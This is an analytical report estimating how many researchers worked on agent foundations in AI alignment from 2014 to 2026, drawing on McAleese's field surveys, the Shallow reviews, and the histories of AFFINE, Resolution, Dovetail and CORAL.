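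Lack of money was probably not the only obstacle. The researchers had no agreed leader at the start, and the same organiser still hoped that someone would found a more structured organisation, or join AFFINE and turn it into one. Funders have little reason to make a large grant to a group that nobody is running, and it is hard to recruit someone to run a group that cannot promise salaries. AFFINE did give Demski an affiliation, though MATS's profile does not show whether the post was full-time or who paid for it.

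In 2026, AFFINE turned to training and ran a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, most with some background in science or mathematics. In its account of the event, AFFINE argued that alignment researchers have not yet stated their central problems properly. Most training programmes expect results within a few months, which pushes newcomers towards problems that are already clearly formulated. AFFINE wanted to give people time to look for better formulations, and thought this would become more important as AI systems took over well-specified technical work.

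The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output. The participants did not believe this at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them directly that they were there to work on ambitious theory and should not choose anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

AFFINE listed 19 mentors, including Demski and Kosoy, though some mentors came for only part of the month. Participants learned mostly from each other. An app let them mark topics they could explain, and anyone who wanted to understand a topic could book a session. AFFINE chose this arrangement partly because good mentors are scarce and partly because it wanted participants to take the initiative.

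A month later, participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there. These high ratings come from people who had chosen to spend a month on the subject, and AFFINE did not report how many of the thirty answered. It also said that it could not measure what it cared about most, whether participants had learned to think freely about the whole problem.

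The seminar adds little to a count of researchers. Thirty people for one month would be 2.5 full-time equivalents over a year if all their time counted as research, but they spent much of it learning. Attendance alone doesn't qualify any of them for the narrow count. Some participants worked or hoped to work in governance or public communication and did not want to become researchers. AFFINE first considered their presence a flaw in the programme, then decided to invite such people deliberately because they reported that the seminar had been more useful to them than events on governance.

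AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and hopes to add a longer fellowship. It still has very little money. In its application for the preparatory work, the core team of Mateusz Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. In the long term, they want to build a hub that would help create and support several research organisations, much like what AFFINE's supporters had wanted for MIRI's researchers in 2024.

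### One institution or several

Resolution, the group's shared employer, began in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from outside the group, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They aim to find principled reasons for confidence that an AI system will behave well in situations its developers cannot test. Jeremy Gillen, who will be on the new team, announced it in the post *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He wrote that it will continue "in the spirit of" MIRI's team and create new theory for understanding minds. The fifth member is Kaarel Hänni, and the team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon. Its first projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

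In 2024, supporters of independence argued that the researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda. Some also expected fundraising to become easier once the research was no longer connected to MIRI's political campaigning, since donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics might then support it.

Only the part about the agenda came true. Demski kept his research programme through two years of uncertain funding, and nobody seems to have made him change it. But the expected money did not arrive. AFFINE raised little for the group, while Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded Resolution up to $160 million within six weeks of their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $52 million depends on how many people Resolution can hire and how much computing power it needs.

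The comparison is imperfect because Resolution's founders had led research at major AI companies and at a government institute. They also proposed a broad programme of theory, experiments and automated research, of which agent foundations is a small part. The grant does not show that Coefficient Giving would have paid for a separate agent foundations institute, even a well-organised one.

Resolution argues in general for putting alignment theorists in one organisation. Researchers in different areas can fill gaps in each other's work, but they need to talk often. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, there will be few exchanges before it arrives. A large organisation is also easier for donors to fund, and it can afford the security that AI companies may demand before they share their most advanced models, which Resolution wants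 to use to automate research.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to agent foundations. One of Gillen's reasons for joining was access to AI tools, but he did not know how much they would help. He also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI systems more capable in general, and so leave less time for alignment. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid that kind of work. He added that the team's joining did not mean it endorsed everything else the organisation did.

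The main risk of joining Resolution is that the team could again lose its employer, as it did at MIRI. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so a team of five would be 6 to 13 per cent of the staff, probably a smaller share than agent foundations researchers had at MIRI in 2020. Resolution has tried to protect its research areas by giving their directors substantial control over research, hiring and team culture. But the directors report to Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, and the organisation initially has only one funder. The team could lose its place if Irving or the funder lost confidence in agent foundations.

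Gillen shares some of the pessimism that led Soares and Yudkowsky to end the MIRI team. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing its development is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in adding to what people know about alignment in the meantime. Resolution's founders put more weight on short-term use. They hope some ideas from agent foundations can be combined with methods for existing language models, and the team may come under pressure to work on that.

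A large employer also has more influence over who gets to work in a small field. One researcher wrote that he had signed an offer to do agent foundations research at Resolution, but that its leaders withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. By his account, they worried that hiring him so early would make it harder to recruit others. He argued that an organisation looking for new foundations should encourage unusual thinking. Some readers agreed, while others thought the worry about recruitment was reasonable. The dispute matters more because the field doesn't have several employers of similar size.

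Resolution acknowledged that it might take researchers and money away from smaller groups. It has set aside a small part of its grant for research elsewhere, and said it would encourage funders to support other organisations. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, although Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later. For now, the newcomers AFFINE trains will mostly have to look for work somewhere else.

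## What surveys of the alignment field say about its size

Stephen McAleese estimated the number of people doing technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, and at about 600 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Calculations from his 2025 list suggest that agent foundations' share of the field fell from about 9 per cent in 2016 to about 1 per cent in 2025. Most of the fall came from growth in other research, and less of it from the end of MIRI's team. The percentages are rough, because some errors in the list make them too high and others make them too low.

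### How McAleese made his estimates

In 2022, McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many people at each worked full time on technical AI safety. He used team pages where he could, then asked people who worked there, counted authors on recent publications and looked at LinkedIn. His estimates added up to 277, with a range of 99 to 558. He got the ends of the range by adding up all his low guesses and all his high guesses, so it is probably too wide for the organisations on the list. It also doesn't account for organisations he missed.

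Eighty of the 277 were in a row called "Other", for independent researchers, students and people in training programmes. McAleese compiled that row by going through authors who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over several months and leaving out anyone who worked at an organisation already on the list. He changed several rows after readers commented, and cut his figure for MIRI from 15 researchers to 10.

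The 2025 list is longer and gives a founding year for each organisation. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the results "an intuitive guess". The rows add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the three groups that closed in 2024: MIRI's research side, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a group at New York University. The total printed under the table is 645, apparently left over from an earlier version that listed one organisation twice. McAleese also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. That count includes MIRI as an advocacy group that began in 2024 and has five people.

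The field probably grew by less than the doubling in three years that the two headline figures suggest. The 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first count. Organisations on the 2025 list that had opened by the end of 2022 account for 386 FTEs, so by this measure the field grew by 56 per cent. This measure leaves out any growth within organisations, and the 2025 list has no "Other" row. The curve McAleese fitted to his data shows growth of 21 per cent a year.

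One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. In 2022 he had estimated that fewer than 50 people worked in the field in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working on AI safety for years, the current total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than he estimates, or 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a different assumption about how organisations grow.

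### The share working on agent foundations

McAleese put four organisations in the agent foundations category: MIRI with 10 FTEs, Dovetail with 5, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. He did not publish the category's share of the field. All the figures below are calculated from his list and cover organisations open at the end of each year.

| Year | Every organisation always at its listed size | Every organisation grows steadily from 1 FTE | Steady growth, with MIRI's actual staff |
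|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 of 108 (9%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3.5–4 of 34 (10–12%) |
| 2020 | 12 of 154 (8%) | 10 of 80 (12%) | 5–9 of 91 (6–10%) |
| 2023 | 18 of 522 (3%) | 15 of 245 (6%) | 8–12 of 245 (3–5%) |
| 2025 | 8 of 604 (1%) | 8 of 604 (1%) | 8 of 604 (1%) |

The first set of shares assumes, as McAleese does, that each organisation has had the same number of staff since it was founded. Under this assumption, agent foundations grew from 12 to 18 FTEs between 2020 and 2023, but its share fell by more than half because new organisations added 362 FTEs of other research. Agent foundations then lost ten FTEs when MIRI changed course. If those ten had stayed, the share in 2025 would still have been 2.9 per cent, so growth in other research explains about three-quarters of the fall in share since 2020.

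McAleese's assumption can't be right for the early years. It gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. It also gives a total of more than 50 for 2015, when one commenter remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily, which is close to what he had done in 2022. However, that method underestimates the size of organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

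The second set of shares follows his suggestion and assumes that closed organisations reached their listed size in the year they closed. The total for 2015 drops to about 25, which fits what the commenter remembered. Agent foundations' share for 2016 more than doubles, to 21 per cent, because MIRI was much older than most of the other organisations and had had more time to grow. McAleese's original assumption therefore makes the early shares too low.

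But McAleese also counted too many agent foundations researchers at MIRI, which makes the shares too high. He gave each organisation a single category, so all ten of MIRI's FTEs count as agent foundations. Only about half of MIRI's researchers worked on the subject in late 2016, and probably 20 to 40 per cent did in early 2020.

The last set of shares corrects for this by using the estimates of MIRI's agent foundations staff already given for each year. For 2016 and 2020 it also uses MIRI's total research staff, but the total for 2023 is unknown, so that row keeps the modelled figure. The results are close to those from McAleese's original assumption because his two errors roughly cancel, partly by luck.

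Other estimates of the whole field were lower than his, at about 30 people in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. The 2020 figure is hard to believe. MIRI expected to have 20 research staff that February, which would leave 30 for DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and everyone else. Around 90 seems more plausible.

The early totals may also be missing groups that no longer exist. All three closures on the list happened in 2024, but at least one technical group probably closed in the fourteen years before that. Adding any missing groups would lower agent foundations' share for those years, though probably not by much, since the field was small.

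### How far to trust the 2025 share

The 2025 figure is based on only eight FTEs, so small mistakes about whom to include are important. One more researcher would raise the share by about 0.16 percentage points.

The most serious omission is people who work independently. When McAleese marked MIRI as closed, its researchers dropped out of his total even if, like Garrabrant and Demski, they carried on with the same work. His list has rows for a couple of individual researchers but not for either of them, and it has no equivalent of the 2022 "Other" row, which counted 80 people. Leaving out independent researchers makes agent foundations' share too low if more than 1.3 per cent of them work on it. Among 80 people, that is just over one person, so Garrabrant and Demski alone exceed the threshold. Counting both as full time raises the share to 1.7 per cent.

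McAleese's figure of five FTEs for Dovetail is probably too high. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), part of a yearly survey of research agendas, put the group at between 1 and 10 FTEs. Dovetail's founder, Alex Altair, said in a comment on the review that the group had averaged about two FTEs over 2024, and he listed five people, including himself. McAleese may have counted the people without allowing for how many were part-time. If Dovetail still had only two FTEs in 2025, the share based on McAleese's list would be 0.8 per cent. McAleese's founding year of 2022 is also doubtful, because Altair described the work as being in its "early days" and said he had not yet used the name Dovetail in public.

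The list also seems to undercount staff at the large AI companies. It has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese said he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model). He acknowledged that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

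The list also undercounts university researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with ten on the list, and pointed out that many academics do safety research without calling it that. The researcher also thought the list was missing many Chinese groups. Few of the people missing from companies and universities are likely to work on agent foundations, so adding them would lower its share. If the total were 900 to 1,200, the eight FTEs listed under agent foundations would be 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of the field.

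A smaller error instead makes the share too low, because some of the 604 FTEs are at organisations that mainly train, host or support researchers. MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Apart Research together have 78 FTEs. Some of these people do research, but even excluding all 78 would raise the share to only 1.5 per cent.

Agent foundations' share of the field is about 0.6 to 1.7 per cent if the count includes Garrabrant and Demski, allows two to five FTEs for Dovetail, and is divided by a total of 600 to 1,200. This excludes any other independent researchers. McAleese's 1 per cent is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate, but a change of half a percentage point would not be meaningful.

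The wide count would add the Alignment Research Center's four FTEs, which McAleese put under theoretical AI safety, and Timaeus's eight, which he put under interpretability. With the eight in agent foundations, that makes 20, or 3.3 per cent of his total. Vincent Conitzer's university group, which McAleese put under multi-agent alignment, has another eight. It mainly studies game theory for AI systems, but some members also study decision theory. Including the whole group would bring the share to 4.6 per cent. Natural abstractions has no row of its own, partly because John Wentworth, its best-known researcher, works independently.

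### The Shallow reviews

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, is the third in a yearly series. It sorts the field by research agenda instead of by organisation, which should suit a subject whose researchers are spread over several small groups. Many of its entries include an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs) and a list of funders, but the entry for agent foundations has neither.

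Entries for closely related agendas do have estimates, though most are too broad to be much help:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Researchers named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | none given | 8, including Demski, Eisenstat and Altair |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | Demski |
| The Learning-Theoretic Agenda | 3 | Kosoy and two others |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Wentworth, Eisenstat and three others |
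| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5, from the Alignment Research Center's line of work |

These numbers can't be added up, because the same person can appear under several agendas. Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling, and Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. The true figure for tiling is probably near the bottom of the range, since Demski is the only person named. The estimate of three for the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, Kosoy's research programme, is more useful, and is close to McAleese's figure of two FTEs for CORAL.

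Five of the eight people named under agent foundations are the ones Altair had listed for Dovetail a year earlier. If those five still amounted to about two FTEs, the eight would come to about five FTEs even if the other three all worked full time. But the list is incomplete. It omits Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten papers and posts in the entry. It also omits Garrabrant, though a paper he co-wrote appears under natural abstractions. Arb Research warned that an omission was not strong evidence that a researcher or paper didn't matter.

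Those ten papers and posts are a little over 1 per cent of the roughly 800 links in the review. This is close to agent foundations' share of McAleese's headcount, but the agreement is weak evidence because the selection of links depends on how much people publish and what the reviewers found. Arb Research also said that, although it tried to include early-stage work, it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. Agent foundations researchers often spend years looking for a precise way to state a problem, so a survey like this probably misses a larger share of their work than of empirical research.

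The reviews are also not very useful for tracking agent foundations from year to year. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* had no general entry for it. It put Dovetail under "Understanding agency", gave Kosoy's agenda its own entry and placed MIRI under "Miscellaneous". The 2025 edition has a general entry because Arb Research reorganised the review around types of solution and relied less on well-known individuals. An entry may therefore appear or disappear between editions only because the headings changed. The number of links also rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the reviewers searched harder.

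Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in 2025. It used language models to collect and sort links, then checked the results by hand and asked about 50 researchers for a quick review. Some mistakes got through. A representative of AE Studio reported that all three paper titles in the company's entry were invented, though the links led to real work, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist. These errors don't directly affect the agent foundations entry, but they are a reason to check any item before relying on it.

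The 2025 review shows how much the size of the whole field depends on how it is defined. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", worked on what it called iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs. Most of them are on the teams that prepare models for release at AI companies. McAleese counted only people who work on safety full time. If there were no overlap, adding 500 people to his 604 would bring the field to about 1,100 and reduce his estimate of agent foundations' share to 0.7 per cent.

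The review's *Methodology* page gives a growth rate of about 20 per cent a year, almost the same as McAleese's 21 per cent. The page gives no source for this figure, so it may not be an independent estimate. The review does not collect public funding figures, according to the same page. In 2024 Arb Research had hoped to show funders how much each agenda had received, but found this hard.

### Events and papers

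A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 sorts 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as foundings, grants and major papers, into 18 research directions. Events in agent foundations become rare after 2021, and the only one in 2024 is MIRI's change of strategy. But papers that use agent foundations vocabulary continue to appear on arXiv, the main online archive for AI research, through 2025.

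The events don't show that research nearly stopped. The compiler warned that the number of events in a research direction partly reflects how thoroughly someone looked for them. Large grants and new institutes are also easy to record, while a mathematician who keeps working without a new employer produces no event, so Demski's and Garrabrant's first two years after MIRI would hardly appear.

The papers are better evidence that the subject survived, but they don't show that it grew. Hardly any arXiv papers matched the search for agent foundations before 2024, although MIRI had been publishing on the subject for a decade. Much of that research appeared on forums and MIRI's website, or used other terms. A later rise in matching papers could come from researchers adopting the name or choosing to publish on arXiv.

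The genealogy is also not independent of the other surveys. It takes many of the newer organisations from an analysis of the field's growth that matches McAleese's list, and research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the Shallow reviews. It would probably omit a small group that both sources had missed.

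## A count of agent foundations researchers year by year

About 14 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on agent foundations in the narrow sense at the end of 2025, roughly the same number as at the end of 2023, when MIRI still had its team. The wide count grew from about 28 to 34 over the same two years. Both counts add up named people and groups, because survey categories miss people who work alone and sometimes list the same person twice. The narrow figures could be wrong by about half in either direction, and the wide figures by more.

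### The groups outside MIRI

Most of the founding years below come from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The 2023 staff figures come from Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of the yearly Shallow reviews. The 2025 figures combine McAleese's estimates with the people Arb Research named.

| Group | Started | Staff in 2023 | Staff in 2025 | Research | Count |
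|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 2017 | 2 | 2–3 | a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited resources | narrow |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 3 | 1 | goals for AI systems written entirely in mathematics | narrow |
| Dovetail | 2022 | 1 | 2–5 | theorems about agents, such as when an agent must contain a model of its world | narrow |
| John Wentworth and collaborators | about 2020 | 2 | 2–4 | natural abstractions | wide |
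| Alignment Research Center (ARC), theory staff | 2021 | unknown | 4–5 | formal explanations of how neural networks behave | wide |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 10 | 8 | singular learning theory | wide |
| Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon | 2022 | 7 | 8 | game theory and decision theory for AI systems | wide, in part |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | 15 | 5 | cooperation between AI systems, to prevent suffering on a vast scale | wide, in part |

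Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), hopes to prove that a method of aligning an AI system works under clearly stated assumptions. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for donations to hire a third researcher, but raised nothing. Arb Research nevertheless named three people at CORAL in 2025, so the money for a third may have come from elsewhere.

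Orthogonal is a European nonprofit that wants to give an AI system a goal defined entirely in mathematics. Its founders worry that a goal stated in human concepts could change meaning as the system learns and revises its own concepts. Leake and Persson wrote out one such mathematical goal in detail in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

Dovetail is harder to date. Its founder, Alex Altair, had been doing research for about three years by early 2025, which fits McAleese's founding year of 2022, but for most of that time there was no group. He built the group through paid fellowships. His co-leader, Alfred Harwood, is a physicist who became interested in agent foundations after joining AI Safety Camp in January 2024, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*.

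One project that Dovetail (2025) offered applicants illustrates the group's work. It builds on a theorem that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Dovetail wanted someone to prove the same result for a more plausible set of goals. The result should then apply to machine learning systems, although the research involves no machine learning.

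Only some of the work by Conitzer's group and the Center on Long-Term Risk belongs in the wide count. Conitzer's group studies bounded rationality and games in which players can simulate each other, both of which are close to MIRI's old questions. But it also studies the computational complexity of games, and it told Gavin that its plan for having an impact was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". The Center on Long-Term Risk has published on updateless decision theory, but much of its other work is about conflict and spite. Gavin's figure of 15 for the Center may include people who were not researchers.

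Some of these groups were clearly still active in 2026. Kosoy was a mentor at AFFINE's seminar that year, and in April the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another round of Dovetail fellowships. Some of Timaeus's researchers had helped found Resolution. The latest estimates for Wentworth, ARC, Conitzer's group and the Center on Long-Term Risk are from 2025, so the 2026 count reuses them. Orthogonal is the most doubtful, because the profile in which Leake describes herself as its head of research is undated, and Persson had joined AFFINE's core team by 2026.

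### How to count part-timers and short grants

Each person counts once, even if Arb Research listed them under several research agendas. Sam Eisenstat counts with MIRI's former staff, and Wentworth has his own row. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate for years but counts only under CORAL.

Unpaid researchers count if they are doing the research. People who organise training or take part in a seminar do not.

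The hours of many part-timers are unknown. Gavin first gave a single figure for a group that uses causal models to study agents, then changed it to between four and eight after a reader pointed out that the total depended on how one counted "small-to-medium slices of time" from doctoral students. People whose hours are unknown count as half-time in the central estimate, quarter-time in the low estimate and full-time in the high estimate.

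For short grants, the count uses hours worked during the year, with 2,000 hours equal to one FTE. Otherwise, someone on a ten-week contract would count as one researcher if the contract included 31 December, but would not be counted if it ended a week earlier.

Dovetail's first fellowship would add four researchers to a count of names, but only about half an FTE to a count of hours. Dovetail reported that it had paid four fellows about $24,000 by mid-February 2025, at $25 an hour, which comes to about 960 hours of work. Four people working full time for the same three months would have worked about 2,000 hours.

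Grant records can also miss work. Before the grant arrived, Altair was already paying one of the future fellows out of his own pocket.

### Working out 2025

The count for 2025 starts with the five researchers of MIRI's last years. Three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Eisenstat, were still doing agent foundations research. Benya Fallenstein and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen may have been, so only the high figure includes them. The low figure is two rather than three because Demski spent part of the year without a salary and some of the three may have worked less than full time.

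CORAL adds three people, or two on McAleese's lower estimate. Orthogonal adds one, with a range from none to two.

Dovetail's first grant was $60,000. After paying fellows $24,000 for 960 hours and spending $3,840 on a website and other services, it had about $32,000 left, enough for another 1,290 hours at the same rate. If roughly half of the first 960 hours also fell in 2025, the fellows worked about 1,770 hours that year, or 0.9 FTE.

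A new group of fellows started in November, and six of them introduced themselves online, including Cifuentes, Stakenborg and Guillermo. Dovetail offered half-time and full-time places, so six people would have added between 0.5 and 1 FTE by the end of December. With Altair and Harwood both full time, the total is about 3.5. Estimates range from two, Altair's own average for 2024, to McAleese's five.

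Two of these fellows arguably belong only in the wide count, because one was studying natural abstractions and the other was moving towards interpretability. But ten weeks of half-time work is only a tenth of an FTE, so moving them would hardly change the result.

Seven other people complete the narrow count. Arb Research's review lists Cole Wyeth's papers and Thane Ruthenis's name under agent foundations. Jeremy Gillen, Ram Potham, Michael K. Cohen, Max Harms and Elliott Thornley studied corrigibility or predicted the behaviour of advanced agents from formal models. Since their hours are unknown, the central estimate counts the seven as 3.5 FTEs.

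A single post isn't enough to qualify someone for the count, so it excludes James Payor, who joined MIRI during its engineering years and published a small result on tiling in 2025.

| Group at the end of 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's last agent foundations researchers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dovetail | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven other researchers | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 |
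| **Narrow count** | **7.75** | **14** | **22** |
| Wentworth and collaborators | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| ARC, theory staff | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Conitzer's group | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Theorists at the UK's AI Security Institute | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Wide count** | **19.75** | **34** | **62** |

The additions for the wide count are rougher. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell count as full time, and two other people working on natural abstractions count as half time. ARC's low figure is based on the assumption that the five people Arb Research named worked half time, and Timaeus's on the assumption that half its staff mainly ran experiments. For Conitzer's group and the Center on Long-Term Risk, the high figures include everyone, and the central figures are guesses at how many people study decision theory.

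The theorists at the AI Security Institute try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training time and computing power. They appear only in the high figure because they work mostly on training and oversight methods, and less on what an agent is.

Adding up all the low figures assumes that every estimate is too high at once, which is unlikely. If the errors in the narrow count were independent, its range would be about 11 to 18. They probably aren't fully independent, because every row would miss researchers who rarely publish, so the wider range of 8 to 22 is safer.

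### The count from 2014 to 2026

The figures below are for the end of each year, except the 2026 figures, which are for early October. They are rounded to whole numbers.

| Year | Narrow: low | Narrow: central | Narrow: high | Wide: low | Wide: central | Wide: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 2020 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
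| 2023 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 17 | 28 | 62 |
| 2025 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 20 | 34 | 62 |
| 2026 | 10 | 17 | 25 | 18 | 37 | 75 |

The figures for 2014, 2017 and 2020 depend mostly on MIRI's staff: three researchers in 2014 and a central estimate of five in each of the later two years. The central figures also include one FTE outside MIRI for 2014, two for 2017 and three for 2020. These additions are guesses, apart from Kosoy and Alex Appel, who were developing infra-Bayesianism by 2020. The hours that MIRI's associates worked are unknown, and the wide figures for these years are even less certain than the central ones.

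For 2023, the central narrow count includes five people at MIRI, two each at CORAL and Orthogonal, and Altair. It also includes three small research efforts, on corrigibility, idealised goal-directed reasoning and definitions of disempowerment. Gavin estimated that these involved seven people, who are assumed to have worked half time, giving 3.5 FTEs. The high wide figure includes up to 12 people working on other theories of agency.

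Gavin's estimate of ten people at Timaeus in 2023 is probably too high for a count of full-time researchers. He put its resources at $145,000, or $14,500 a person, which would not have paid ten salaries for long. The central wide count therefore includes four people from Timaeus.

The central estimate for the narrow count in 2026 includes five people on Resolution's agent foundations team, three at CORAL and about five FTEs at Dovetail. Dovetail's figure assumes two rounds of fellows, with a few fellowships extended to a full year. The estimate now includes Gillen under Resolution instead of "other researchers", and still includes half an FTE for Orthogonal. The high estimate for the wide count allows for ten more theorists at Resolution, which was still hiring.

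ARC, Timaeus and Conitzer's group, all founded after 2020, account for 15 of the 22 FTEs added to the wide count between 2020 and 2025. Most of the growth therefore came from new research near agent foundations rather than a revival of MIRI's programme.

### The number of people and their share of the field

Between 2020 and 2025 the central narrow count of agent foundations researchers rose from 8 to 14, an increase of 75 per cent. The whole field grew more than sixfold over the same period, from about 91 FTEs to McAleese's figure of 604, so the share working on agent foundations fell from 9 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

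The 2025 share is higher than the 1 per cent in McAleese's list because it includes independent agent foundations researchers he left out. It is somewhat too high because his total still omits independent researchers on other subjects. If the field had 1,200 people, 14 researchers would be 1.2 per cent.

If the field keeps growing by 21 per cent a year, a subject with 14 researchers has to add about three a year to keep its share. Agent foundations' share could therefore fall around the time of the closure of MIRI's team even if nobody stopped working on the subject.

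### What changed after June 2024

Agent foundations could have lost people, full-time pay or an employer when MIRI's team ended. Comparing the central estimates by group helps show which of these it lost.

| Group | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's last agent foundations researchers | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
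| Dovetail | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other researchers | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **14** | **16.5** |

Agent foundations lost at most two of MIRI's five researchers. It may have lost none, because the drop from five to three reflects missing information about Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen. If both continued, the 2025 total would be 16, more than in 2023. Even if both stopped, Dovetail's growth made up for the loss in numbers.

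The fellows did not make up for the loss in experience. Dovetail said in 2025 that newcomers needed about six weeks to learn enough to see how the ideas related to its research problems, which leaves about four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. Altair had also found that fellows spent most of the three-month first fellowship learning. They wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with original but small results, and two opinion pieces. Without fellows, the 2025 count would be about 12.4, slightly below 2023. So the number of people with several years in the subject probably fell a little, or at best stayed level.

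The number of full-time salaries was lower in late 2024, though the count of researchers shows no dip then. MIRI had paid five salaries. In the autumn of 2024 Demski was still working without one, and it is unknown how Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen were funded, so the field had lost between one and three of the five. The new positions at Dovetail were mostly short and paid £36,000 a year for full-time work in 2025. After his first fellowship, Altair was still looking for enough money to hire people full time for at least a year.

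The clearest loss was MIRI as an employer. At the end of 2023, it accounted for 37 per cent of the narrow count, all in long-term research jobs. Two years later Dovetail was the largest group, with 25 per cent, and nearly half of its FTEs came from fellows on short contracts. In 2026 the field had a large employer again, Resolution, with 30 per cent of the narrow count. The fall after June 2024 was therefore mainly a two-year gap in secure employment. Few people are known to have left the subject, but the gap may have discouraged others from entering it, and a headcount would not include them.

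### When AI models do part of the work

An FTE in 2026 may also represent more research than one in 2023, because AI models can help more with the work. In AFFINE's account of its 2026 seminar, Demski said that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 model had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and he felt he could keep making progress with it in a way he could not before. The organisers found Fable, a newer Claude model, much better still at technical mathematics.

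AFFINE expects such models to help most with problems that are already stated precisely and have answers that are easy to check. Agent foundations researchers do some work like this, such as proving a theorem once they have the right definitions. But they also spend a lot of time looking for the definitions, and AFFINE expects models to be weaker there. It also points out that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves, so checking may take up some of the time saved.

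How much AI assistance raises output depends on how researchers divide their time. Suppose someone spends half of each week on proofs and other well-specified work, and a model makes that half three times as fast. A week's work then takes two-thirds of a week, so output rises by 50 per cent. Even if the model did that half instantly, output would only double. If everyone in the 2026 narrow count gained 50 per cent, about 17 researchers would do as much as 25 without AI assistance. That difference is larger than any change in the central narrow count from one row of the table to the next.

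These percentages are only illustrative. Demski did not say how much faster he worked, and researchers can easily misjudge their own speed. He is also one of the most experienced people in the field, and someone still learning which theorems are worth proving might gain much less.

AI assistance could also change agent foundations' share of alignment research without changing headcount. Empirical researchers write a lot of code and can often test it quickly, so models may speed them up more than they speed up people working on definitions. Agent foundations would then make up a smaller share of the field's research than of its researchers. The opposite could happen if models became good at proposing definitions as well as proving theorems.

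## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and what followed them

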